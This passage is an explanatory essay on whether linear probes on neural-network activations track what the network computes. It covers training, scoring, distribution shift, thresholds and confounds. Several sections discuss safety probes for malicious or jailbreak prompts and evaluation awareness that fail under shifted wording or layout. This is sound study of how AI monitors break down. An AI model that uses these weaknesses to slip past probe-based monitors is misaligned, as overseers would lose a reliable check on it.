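# Do linear probes capture the computation a network uses to generalise to unseen inputs?

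## Linear probes and what it means for a probe and a network to generalise

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to read off some property of the network's input, such as whether a film review is favourable or whether a request is malicious. Training the probe doesn't change the network. If the probe predicts the property well, the activations carry information about it, and researchers have often also concluded that the network represents the property in the form the probe found. This second conclusion is in doubt because researchers have repeatedly found that a probe can do well on inputs like those it was trained on but badly on new ones, even when the network still answers the new ones correctly. In such cases, the probe seems not to have tracked whatever the network computes to get those answers right.

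A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights the network learned in training, and passes a new list on. The list a layer computes for a given input is called an activation. It is a vector h of d numbers, where d is usually between several hundred and several thousand. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute an activation for every token position at every layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes these vectors as a running total, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Part of what a layer adds comes from earlier positions in the text, so the vector at the last token can hold information about the whole passage, which is why many probes use it.

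### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations distinguish favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. She collects 2,000 reviews and gives each a label y, 1 for favourable and 0 for unfavourable. She picks a layer and a token position, runs each review through the network with its weights frozen, and saves the activation vector h at that layer and position. She now has 2,000 pairs of a vector and a label, and predicting y from h is an ordinary statistical problem that no longer involves the network.

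The usual tool for a yes-or-no label is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activation's numbers into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a vector of d weights and b a single number, the bias. The fitting procedure looks for the w and b that make the following loss as small as possible over the n training examples:

loss = −(1/n) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

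The first part grows when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The second is a penalty with adjustable strength λ that keeps the weights small. The problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. When the target is a quantity rather than a category, the probe's prediction is w·h + b itself, and the probe is usually fitted by least squares.

A probe of this kind only measures how far h extends along w, which is a direction in the space of activations. Adding any vector at right angles to w, however large, does not change the score. A trained probe therefore consists of one direction, in a space with perhaps 4,096 dimensions, and one threshold.

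With 4,096 dimensions and only 2,000 reviews, some w will almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the researcher assigned the labels by tossing a coin. A probe's score on its training data therefore means very little, and she has to test it on held-out inputs, which she did not use in fitting. Trying forty layers and reporting the best is also a form of fitting, so she has to choose the layer without using the test inputs. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) does this well. It sets aside 20% of the training data to choose the layer, the position and the penalty, then runs the chosen probe once on a separate test set.

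Two common measures of a probe's success are accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is the share of held-out inputs that the probe labels correctly, usually by answering "yes" when p exceeds 0.5. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negatives above positives. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing b does not affect it. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) prefers AUROC because it does not depend on a threshold.

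A classifier can rank inputs well and still have chance accuracy if its threshold is in the wrong place. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from some premises. Half did, and the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet the gap between its internal scores for YES and NO ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. A probe can fail in the same way on new inputs if all their activations sit further along the probe's direction w than the training activations did.

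For quantities the measure is R², the share of variance that the probe predicts:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ŷ is the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. Always predicting the average scores 0. There is no lower limit, and a probe that extrapolates badly can score far below zero: *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), which probes robot-control models for the positions of objects, reports any value below −1 as −1.

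### Decodable information and used information

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, traces probing to two 2015 studies of word vectors. The name, and the idea of putting a probe at every layer, come from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many points without disturbing what they measure. They studied networks that classify images, and each probe was trained to predict the same classes from a single layer. In ResNet-50, a network trained on photographs from a thousand categories, the probes' error on new images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, with one very small increase along the way.

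No layer can add information about the input that the previous layer lacked, so that result cannot mean that the deeper layers contain more information about the photograph. Alain and Bengio explained it by proposing that the layers rearrange the information until a linear classifier can use it. They intended probes mainly for diagnosing networks. For example, they built a 128-layer network with a shortcut past its first half. It trained successfully, but their probes showed that no useful signal was passing through that half.

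A property is decodable from an activation if a specified kind of probe can recover it. The kind must be specified because a more flexible probe may easily recover a property that a linear probe misses. Information is used if changing it in the activations would change the network's output. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) illustrates the difference with a phrase from neuroscience, "decoding from the retina". A good enough decoder could identify objects from the signals in a retina, even though the retina does not recognise objects. Activations can likewise contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Belinkov attributes the problem to the probing procedure, in which the researcher trains the network first and then trains the probe without using any information about what the network does with h.

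Some probing work makes the strong assumption that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it, as Davies and Khakzar (2024) explain in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. Very few careful authors would now accept this. As is typical of current practice, *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) treats probe accuracy as a measure of decodability and makes no causal claim. Showing that a model uses the property requires a different experiment, in which a researcher intervenes on the activations.

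The linear representation hypothesis, in its best-known wording, holds that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version, on which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version looks false because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one kind of recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric layers. The weak version has plenty of support, including directions for sentiment, grammatical gender and the latitude and longitude of places, but it is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is definite only relative to a model, a layer, a definition of the feature and a dataset. The dataset matters most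 here because a direction that tracks a property in one dataset may not track it in another.

### Two generalisations

To generalise is, roughly, to apply what was learned to new cases. The term can refer to the network or the probe, since both are trained. In Belinkov's notation, a network f is trained on a dataset D_O, and a probe g is trained on a dataset D_P of activations and labels. The network generalises if it gives right answers on inputs outside D_O, and the probe generalises if it gives right labels for activations outside D_P. Either can happen without the other. The two may even involve different tasks, as in Belinkov's example of a network that classifies the sentiment of a text while the probe predicts parts of speech. Comparing them is informative only where the network's right answer depends on the property the probe predicts.

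The datasets also differ enormously in size. The film-review probe was trained on 2,000 reviews and the language model on a large part of the written internet, so restaurant reviews are new to the probe but not to the model. If the probe fails on restaurant reviews while the model classifies them correctly, the reason may simply be that the probe was trained on a narrow sample. To say that the network itself is generalising, a researcher must know that the inputs are new to the network too. This is easy to arrange for a small network trained from scratch on known data, but it can be close to impossible for a commercial language model.

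Inputs can also be new to different degrees. The standard test shuffles the available data and holds out a random part, so that training and test inputs come from the same source in the same proportions. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, note that for decades most language systems were tested only this way, and that systems relying on crude shortcuts and memorisation could still score very highly. The alternative is to test under a distribution shift, a systematic difference between training and test inputs, such as a different topic, a different language or longer sentences. Even a test with a deliberate shift can be too easy. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, found that splits designed to be as hard as possible often still underestimated the error on newly collected text of the same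 kind.

Probes can score lower on data from a new source than on data from the sources they were trained on. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts. The probe's AUROC dropped mildly, from 0.997 on held-out prompts from the training sources to 0.912 on prompts from a dataset it had never seen. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) trained linear and non-linear probes to rate essay writers' proficiency in a foreign language. On a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the probes averaged 0.587 on a random fifth of the essays and 0.379 on a withheld collection. On the withheld collection, they barely beat a baseline that used only the lengths of essays, sentences and words.

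Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, also classified prompts as malicious or benign. One of their classifiers, trained on the activations of Gemma-3-27b, fell from 99.4% accuracy on a random split to 0.0% on HarmBench. HarmBench contains only malicious prompts, so the classifier called every one of them benign. It failed completely as a safety filter, but its scores might still have ranked malicious prompts above benign ones.

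A probe's accuracy can collapse on new data even when the information is still present. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer was correct, and most failed once the test data differed much from the training data. Linear probes trained and tested within each dataset still did well, so correctness was decodable in each dataset, but apparently not with the same weights w.

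### Four ways a probe and a network can turn out

All of those scores concern the probe alone. To relate the probe to the network, a researcher has to score both on the same new inputs, as *FactoryBench* (2026) does for a language model on machine faults. The probe and the network can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. Villuri and colleagues give examples of three, from the logic task and from a second task in which the model must work out where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. They tested their logic probes on argument structures absent from the probes' training data.

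| Probe on new inputs | Network on new inputs | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Logic task, Qwen3-8B: probe AUROC 0.989, model 94.3% correct when restricted to YES or NO (Villuri and colleagues) | The probe may be following the network's computation, or may reach the same answers another way |
| Right | Wrong | Logic task, Qwen3-0.6B: probe AUROC 0.964, model 50% correct (Villuri and colleagues) | The information is decodable, and the output fails to express it |
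| Wrong | Wrong | Ant task with long paths: probe AUROC 0.58, the model's own YES and NO scores 0.54 (Villuri and colleagues) | The network has probably not worked out the answer |
| Wrong | Right | A probe that fails under a distribution shift which the network survives | The network reaches the answer by something the probe does not track |

The puzzling case is when a probe gets unseen inputs wrong but the network gets them right. Even then, some linear probe on the last layer of a language model would get them right. When the model chooses between YES and NO, its answer depends only on whether u·h is positive, where h is its final activation and u is a fixed direction set by its output weights, as Villuri and colleagues point out. Using u as a probe on h therefore gives the same answers as the model. If the trained probe fails, it either learned a different direction or was trained on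 activations from elsewhere in the network.

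## What can be inferred when the probe fails and the network does not

When a probe gets new inputs wrong and the network gets them right, it is tempting to conclude that the probe never read what the network uses. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The network answers the new inputs correctly.
2. It could not do so without computing the property z.
3. The probe reads z wrongly on those inputs.
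4. So the probe never read what the network uses.

The three premises are reasonable, and in a careful experiment they may all be true, but each needs its own evidence. Even then, the conclusion requires a further assumption, that if a probe had found the network's own variable, it would keep reading it correctly wherever the network does. A misplaced threshold in the probe is enough to make that assumption false.

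### Whether the network needs z

A network choosing between two options gets half its answers right by guessing, so a researcher has to establish that it can do the task. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested this with puzzles that each describe a small graph in which two opening moves, A and B, lead along separate paths to different rewards. The model must name the better move. Sion dropped three models that scored between 55% and 61% on the easiest puzzles, little better than chance. Gemma-4-31B solved all 60 easy puzzles and 48 of 60 harder ones, which had paths four steps long. Sion then scored the probe only on puzzles that Gemma had answered correctly.

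The probe had to identify, from six candidates, the second place on the path the model did not choose. It was right on both puzzles in a matched pair for 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with about 2.8% for random guessing and 19.5% for a baseline that used only a few features of the text and the model's answer. The network answered correctly, but it may not have needed to know the second place on the rejected path. It could have found the larger reward, traced the path from there back to the first move, and ignored the other path.

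Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses an example to show that success at a task does not reveal how it was done. A driver called Maha has to collect her children from school and has never driven there from where she is now. If she gets there, she may have used a map, tried every street in turn, or followed a rule that happens to work in her town, such as taking every right turn. Language models use such rules too. Yetman cites a 2019 study in which BERT, an early language model, judged whether one sentence followed from another partly by checking whether the first contained all the words of the second. This method works on many common datasets but fails on sentences chosen to defeat it.

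A shortcut that substitutes for z may work just as well on new inputs, so success on them does not by itself rule it out. To show that the network needs z, the researcher has to find inputs on which z and the likely substitutes lead to different answers.

### Whether the probe looked in the right place

If the network does need z, a probe may still fail because it reads only one layer at one position, and z may be somewhere else. Harding (2023) notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that in many experiments simple probes succeed only in a run of neighbouring middle layers. Sion took every activation from the last token of the prompt, so the probes could not detect anything that Gemma stored only at earlier tokens. The network may also store z in a form that no linear probe can read.

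The probe may be faulty. Sion's probe compared the activation with a fixed vector for each candidate's name, but Sion later discovered that these vectors could not reliably recover even some names printed in the prompt, so the probe was not much use for finding a hidden plan. A redesigned test passed its checks on known information but scored 52.1%, well within chance variation from the 50% expected from guessing. Sion concluded only that this method had not found the information, not that the model lacked it.

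Sion's case differs from the puzzling one, though, because Sion's first probe never worked, even on the kind of puzzles it was trained on. When a probe does well on familiar inputs, we at least know that the layer, position and fitting procedure can produce a probe that works on those inputs. If it then fails on new inputs, a fault in the probing setup is a less likely explanation.

### A good direction with a bad threshold

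If the film-review probe scores every favourable training review 1 and every unfavourable one −1, a threshold of 0 classifies them all correctly. If every score is then 3 higher on restaurant reviews, favourable reviews score 4 and unfavourable ones score 2. Both scores are above 0, so the probe classifies every review as favourable, and its accuracy is 50% if half of them are. But every favourable review still scores above every unfavourable one, so the AUROC is 1. Moving the threshold to 3 restores perfect accuracy without changing w.

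This happens if the change of subject adds the same vector v to every activation:

w·(h + v) + b = (w·h + b) + w·v, with w·v = 3

If the network's later layers compared h with a fixed threshold along exactly the probe's direction w, the shift v would make them fail too. Since they don't fail, they either correct for the shift or use a slightly different direction u, for which u·v = 0. The difference between w and u can be tiny. If w has length 1 and v has length 60, an angle of about three degrees between w and u is enough for the shift to move the probe's scores by 3 while leaving the value along u unchanged. This kind of failure may therefore show that w is not exactly the direction the network uses, but a probe fitted to 2,000 reviews should not be expected to find that direction exactly.

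In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for breaches of regulations on datasets they had left out when fitting it. Its mean AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 when they fitted it to the same dataset, so its ranking was worse but still well above chance. With a threshold carried over from other domains, however, the probe classified 77% to 94% of negative examples as positive. They concluded that the direction transfers but the threshold has to be set again in each domain. A high false positive rate therefore doesn't show, on its own, that a probe's direction is unusable.

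A researcher cannot safely correct the threshold from the new scores alone. If 80% of the new reviews are favourable, the average score rises from 0 to 0.6 although no individual score has shifted. When the two groups' scores overlap, the best threshold is then lower, because a doubtful review is now more likely to be favourable. Raising the threshold to the new average increases errors, as *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) proves for bell-shaped scores. A real shift in the scores could produce the same average but would require a higher threshold, so the researcher needs some labels from the new inputs to tell which change has occurred.

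Suppose instead that favourable restaurant reviews score −1 and unfavourable ones score 1. The AUROC is 0, and no threshold gets more than half of the reviews right. A network that used this direction the way the probe does would have got every review wrong. The actual network got them right, which is real evidence that it does not use this direction to classify them.

Ranking failures tend to be messier in practice. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, trained probes to predict, before Gemma-3-4B began its answer to a medical question, whether the answer would be wrong. The mean AUROC fell from 0.624 on questions from the same collection as the training data to 0.558 on other collections, which is too low for any threshold to yield a useful detector. One pairing of training and test collections scored 0.378, but its test set had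 only 19 wrong answers among 130, so the exact figure is unreliable. The result also isn't direct evidence about how the model answers medical questions, since a model can answer a question without first predicting whether its answer will be wrong.

Some failures fall between the two. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on matched pairs of a harmful and a harmless input. The probes ranked the two inputs in a pair correctly 83% to 93% of the time, but even with a threshold refitted on labelled pairs, the error was still 23% to 33%. The paper does not establish the cause. Each pair's scores may be shifted by a different amount. If the harmful and harmless inputs score 4 and 2 in one pair and 1 and −1 in another, the order within each pair is correct, but the harmful input at 1 falls below the harmless one at 2. The AUROC over all four inputs is then 0.75, and even the best single threshold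 misclassifies one of them.

### Three conclusions of different strength

The most modest conclusion is that this probe is not a general detector of z. Supporting this conclusion requires correct labels, a fair sample of new inputs and a low score for the probe, but no information about the network's own performance. The threshold is part of the probe, so a bad threshold counts as a failure here. That may be all that matters to someone who wanted to use the probe as a filter.

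The probe's failure alone doesn't show that the network uses something other than the probe's direction. The network must also succeed on the same inputs, and the probe must rank those inputs wrongly rather than just have a misplaced threshold. There must also be some reason to think that the network's answer depends on the probed variable, z, at the layer and position where the probe reads. Even then, the evidence covers only the new inputs. A network may have more than one way of computing z, and could use the probe's direction for film reviews and another direction for restaurant reviews. Failure on restaurant reviews therefore doesn't show that the network never uses the probe's direction. To find out what the network uses on film reviews, the researcher has to intervene on its activations for film reviews.

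The strongest conclusion is that the network does not represent z at all. The tempting argument cannot support this, because its second premise is that the network computes z. Without that premise, nothing about z follows from the network's correct answers. Evidence for the conclusion would have to come from a wide search for a representation of z that found none.

One failed probe is poor evidence that information is absent. The failure of every probe tried is strong evidence, though it could still be misleading. Yetman compares a probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too, but an adult may succeed where the child gets stuck. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states the asymmetry formally. Two inputs that get different scores from a probe must have different activations, but inputs that get the same score may also have different activations.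 If a linear probe reads only one direction out of 4,096, z may be encoded in the other 4,095 dimensions.

An easy further check is to train a fresh probe on some of the new inputs and test it on the rest. If the fresh probe succeeds, as it did for Stacey and colleagues, that counts against the strongest conclusion but doesn't change the case against the original probe.

### What it takes to represent a property

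The discussion so far has not defined "represent", and philosophers of cognitive science have set stricter conditions for using the word than machine-learning researchers usually do. Harding draws three criteria from their work. The activations a network produces over a task's inputs represent a property if they carry information about it, the network uses that information to perform the task, and an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory, and proposes a test for each that uses probes.

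For information, the test is whether some probe succeeds on held-out inputs. Write H(Z) for the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activation, and H(Z|h) for what remains afterwards. The information is the difference, and a probe's average loss on the task's inputs can't be lower than H(Z|h), so

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h) ≥ H(Z) − loss

If half the reviews are favourable, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.3 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about Z. A probe that is confidently wrong might have a loss of 2 bits, which shows only that they carry at least −1 bit. Information can't be negative, so this bound tells us nothing new, and the high loss doesn't limit how much information the activations could carry.

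There is a further reason not to read much into a failed probe on a language model. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that transformer language models give different input texts different activations, and presents an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations. The activations therefore contain the information about any property that the text determines. If representing a property only requires containing that information, a failed linear probe is almost no evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

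To test whether the network uses a property z, the researcher changes an activation so that probes for z predict it with less confidence, keeps probes for other properties as steady as possible, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. If z is whether a subject is singular, a model that was choosing "is" over "are" should move towards giving the two words equal probability. A switch from "is" to "was" would not count. Harding uses a range of plausible probes to stand in for the later layers, because nobody knows how those layers read z, and she includes only probes that succeed. A probe that fails on the task's inputs is therefore excluded, which leaves open whether the network uses z. Whether a probe is excluded depends on how the researcher defines the task. A probe that succeeds on film reviews is included if the task covers only those, but may not be if the task also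 covers restaurant reviews.

The criterion about misrepresentation is the most interesting one for a failed probe. It is needed because information alone leaves no room for error. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats Jerry Fodor's closely related "disjunction problem" as a test for any theory of representation. Suppose that dogs usually cause some state in an animal's brain, but a fox on a dark night causes it too. Does the state represent dogs, and so misrepresent the fox, or does it represent "dog or fox", and so apply correctly to both? The same question arises for a direction that scores high for favourable film reviews and for unfavourable restaurant reviews.

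For Harding, an activation misrepresents z if correcting what it encodes about z, while leaving the rest unchanged, would improve the network's output. Her example is a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the explanation, changing the activation to mark the word as a noun should make the model more inclined to accept the sentence. The same test applies to the restaurant reviews. If the probe's direction were the network's representation of z, the network would be misrepresenting z on every review that the probe gets wrong, and its answers on those reviews should be worse. They aren't, so the error is more likely to be the probe's.

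Yetman objects to inferring an accurate representation from right answers, because a system can easily succeed with an inaccurate one. A driver whose map of Toronto has the highways right and everything else wrong will do well if she keeps to the highways. Similarly, a network could misrepresent z and still answer correctly, because the mistake doesn't affect the answer or because a later layer compensates for it. Yetman would drop the criterion about misrepresentation. The objection seems right, and Harding herself allows that an incorrect representation will usually, but not always, hurt performance. But it only weakens the inference and doesn't rule it out, particularly if the network is right on hundreds of varied inputs whose answers depend on z.

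Yetman also thinks that Harding ties representation too closely to single tasks. A map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, and a representation of z should likewise help explain the network's behaviour wherever z matters. By that standard, a direction that follows z only in film reviews explains little about how the network handles restaurant reviews. But Yetman accepts that how robust the behaviour has to be depends on what one is trying to explain. Someone interested only in film reviews could still say that the direction represents z there, provided an intervention shows that the network uses it.

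## When the training inputs let the probe learn a different feature

A probe can rank new inputs in exactly the wrong order even when the network and the fitting procedure both work correctly. This can happen when a second feature matches the label throughout the training inputs. Suppose every favourable film review in the training set is long and every unfavourable one is short. Length is then a confound, a feature that matches the label in the probe's training inputs but may not match it in other inputs. Because the labels fit both opinion and length, these reviews contain no information about which one the researcher meant.

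### What a probe learns from two features that always agree

Let a be 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and let b be 1 for a long review and −1 for a short one. Suppose the network stores both features in the activation:

h = αa·u + βb·v

Here u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, and the positive numbers α and β measure how strongly the network stores each feature. In training a = b, so every activation is either αu + βv or its negative. Many probes separate these two points perfectly, including one that uses only u and one that uses only v.

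When some probe can separate the training examples perfectly, logistic regression with a very small penalty approaches the largest-margin classifier, whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) explains this result. With only two points, the boundary lies halfway between them, at right angles to the line joining them, so w points along αu + βv. A larger penalty wouldn't change the direction here, because any other component of w would add to the penalty without changing any training review's score.

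Taking w = αu + βv, the scores are:

- when a = b, w·h = (α² + β²)a
- when a = −b, w·h = (α² − β²)a

With α = 1 and β = 2, the training reviews score 5 or −5, and the probe classifies them all correctly. But short favourable reviews score −3 and long unfavourable ones score 3, so the probe gets all of these wrong and its AUROC drops from 1 to 0. If the network's later layers read only u, they still receive u·h = a for every review, and the network stays right. Held-out reviews from the original collection wouldn't reveal the problem, because length matches opinion in those too.

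If α = 2 and β = 1 instead, the scores are 5a on the training reviews and 3a on the new ones. The probe now classifies every review correctly, although a fifth of its score on the training reviews comes from length. So a probe can pass a test on new inputs without having isolated the direction the network uses. Mixed test sets can also mislead. If all four combinations of opinion and length are equally common, the probe with α = 1 and β = 2 is right on every review that pairs opinion and length as in training, and wrong on every other review. Its overall accuracy of 50% and AUROC of 0.75 make it look like a weak detector instead.

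A fresh probe trained only on the new reviews, where length and opinion always disagree, would learn αu − βv. With α = 1 and β = 2, it would be right on all of those reviews and wrong on all the original ones. Stacey and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern, in which probes worked within each dataset but mostly failed to transfer. Probes can fail to transfer even when the network represents the property the same way in each dataset. In the example, the direction u works for both sets of reviews, but neither probe learned it.

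Training on both kinds of review should help. In the two-dimensional example, adding a single exception, a short favourable review, makes the largest-margin probe point exactly along u. But real activations have thousands of dimensions, so a probe can use the confound to classify most examples and fit the exceptions using noise in their individual activations. Holstege and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 training examples and about 2,000 dimensions, nearly all of which were noise. The confound agreed with the label 90% of the time, and its scale was five times that of the real feature. Ordinary logistic regression relied heavily on the confound and fitted the hundred or so exceptions with noise, so it did badly on test data where the confound agreed with the label only half the time.

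The reason is that the penalty on w favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. Suppose direction k contributes c_k standard deviations to the probe's score, and the activations have variance λ_k along it. The size of w is then

‖w‖² = Σ c_k² / λ_k

so the same contribution costs less from a direction with a large variance. A confound that the network stores strongly is cheap to use.

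Holstege and colleagues propose whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction before the probe is fitted. Whitening raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on the worst-classified combination of bird and background in Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. It made no significant difference on a language dataset where the confound was the presence of negation words. Whitening helps only if the confound varies more than the real feature. It can't help if a always equals b, because the training activations then vary along one direction, and no rescaling can split that direction into u and v.

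### Probes that read layout and wording

Researchers have trained probes to detect whether a language model is being evaluated or helping an ordinary user. The usual training set contrasts benchmark questions with user chats. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as multiple choice, and chats don't, so layout almost perfectly predicts the label.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after matching the lengths of the two sets of prompts, and then tested it on prompts whose layout and context disagreed. When user requests were rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluation. It classified none of a set of conversational prompts from an evaluation dataset as evaluation. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone, but without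 the benchmark layout, had almost no effect. This is close to the case where β is larger than α, because the probe is right when layout and context agree and almost always wrong when they don't.

A flaw in the test prompts initially made the effect look weaker. The probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. The language model that wrote them had filled in some of the answers, which real benchmark prompts leave blank. After Devbunova removed these answers, the figure rose to 94–95%.

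A probe trained on all four combinations of layout and context did much better. It classified 7.2% of the rewritten user requests and 100% of the conversational evaluation prompts as evaluation. A linear probe can therefore separate evaluation prompts from user requests in both layouts, but it may not be detecting context. All the user requests, rewritten or not, came from one collection of chats, and all the evaluation prompts came from other datasets. The test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources instead. Devbunova doesn't claim that the model lacks a representation of being evaluated, and didn't test whether the model treats the two contexts differently.

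Single words can also be confounds. In *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUROC of probes for malicious prompts fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when highly predictive words were removed. The paper describes these probes as keyword counters, and they probably did depend on words. But a probe with no cues left would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probe ranked nearly all the malicious prompts below the benign ones, so the edited prompts must still have contained cues that misled it.

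Training a classifier on word counts alone, without any activations, shows how well the wording predicts the label. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that such a classifier detects toxic text and prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98. A probe with a similar score on those tasks may have learned only distinctive vocabulary. A word-count classifier should do less well on sentiment, because word counts can't capture that "not bad" is praise.

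If a probe is more accurate than a classifier trained on word counts, that is some evidence that it uses more than vocabulary. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) classified prompts by Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts educational tasks into six levels from recall to creation. The word-count classifier reached 73% accuracy and the probes reached 90%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The gap might still come from surface features that word counts leave out, such as word order or layout.

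Inputs with deliberately misleading wording are a harder test for probes. *Structured but Silent* (2026) classified requests on three scales, according to the capabilities needed to carry them out. On the ordinary test set, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three right 94.0% of the time, and a classifier using word counts did so 83.3% of the time. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes' accuracy fell to 60.5% and the word-count classifier's to 38.6%. The probes evidently use some information besides the words that mislead the word-count classifier, but they still lost about a third of their accuracy. A direction that mixes the intended feature with a confound would produce this pattern.

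Sometimes the confound is a property of a whole collection of texts. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan trained proficiency probes on nine collections of essays, each with its own language, exam questions and spread of grades. Only 2 of the 806 Italian essays were in the top two of the study's five levels, and only 1 of the 488 essays in one English collection was below the middle level. A probe that recognised Italian could rule out the top two levels for the Italian essays with almost no mistakes, but that would not help with a new collection in Estonian.

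### When the source of the data is the label

In the extreme case, the examples for each label come from a different source. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, studied whether the language model Qwen3-14B has separate internal representations of three kinds of reasoning. They took 250 tasks from each of three benchmarks and labelled them by benchmark: logic problems from LogiQA as deductive, science questions from ARC-Challenge as inductive, and tasks from αNLI, which ask for the better explanation of two observations, as abductive. The model answered 86% of the 750 tasks correctly. A probe on the last prompt token at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

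Sahoo and colleagues suspected that the probe was detecting format. They fitted a regression that predicted each activation from the task's source, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the prediction from the activation. A probe trained on what remained was right about 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that the separation was entirely due to format.

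This doesn't follow, because source and label coincide exactly. In the two-feature example, let a be the type of reasoning and b the source. Since a = b, the activation is

h = b(αu + βv)

A regression on b predicts h perfectly, so subtracting the prediction leaves nothing, even if β is 0 and the network stored only the type of reasoning. Real activations also vary from task to task within a source, and that variation survives the subtraction. But the regression removes the average differences between the three groups, whatever caused them, and a linear probe mainly relies on those differences. The probe's accuracy would therefore have dropped to chance whether it had used format or the reasoning itself. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal. They suggest a gentler version that leaves source out of the regression, but they didn't run it.

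Their other checks don't settle the matter. The probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, though both have four options, so it wasn't relying only on the number of options. They also report 33.3% accuracy for a classifier given only the number of options. That figure is odd because αNLI is the only source with two options, so a classifier could identify it every time and guess between the other two, which would give 66.7%.

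They also took the difference between the average activations of two reasoning types and added it to the model's activations. The model then solved 40.0% of a set of at most 15 tasks that it had previously got wrong. Twenty random vectors of the same length gave 31.7% on average, and five of them did at least as well as the chosen vector, so p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. With 15 tasks, the gap between the chosen vector and the random average is about one task, so an experiment this small could easily miss a real effect.

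The probe may well have read format, since the three benchmarks differ in so many obvious ways that it would hardly need anything else. But the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, and no statistical correction applied to these 750 tasks could. Separating them would require tasks of all three types written in the same format, or at least some tasks of different types from the same source.

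### Features that never vary in training

Suppose a researcher has balanced her film reviews for length, vocabulary and source, and removed every other confound she can think of, so that the only thing the reviews all share is that they are about films. A feature that never varies can't be correlated with the label, but in the blog post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), Sam Marks argued that it might still cause problems. The post concerns the exclusive-or (XOR) of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is true. If features a and b take the values 1 and −1, their product a·b carries the same information, since it is 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ.

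Let b now be 1 for a film review and −1 for a restaurant review, and suppose the network also stores the product, along a third direction x at right angles to the others:

h = αa·u + βb·v + γab·x

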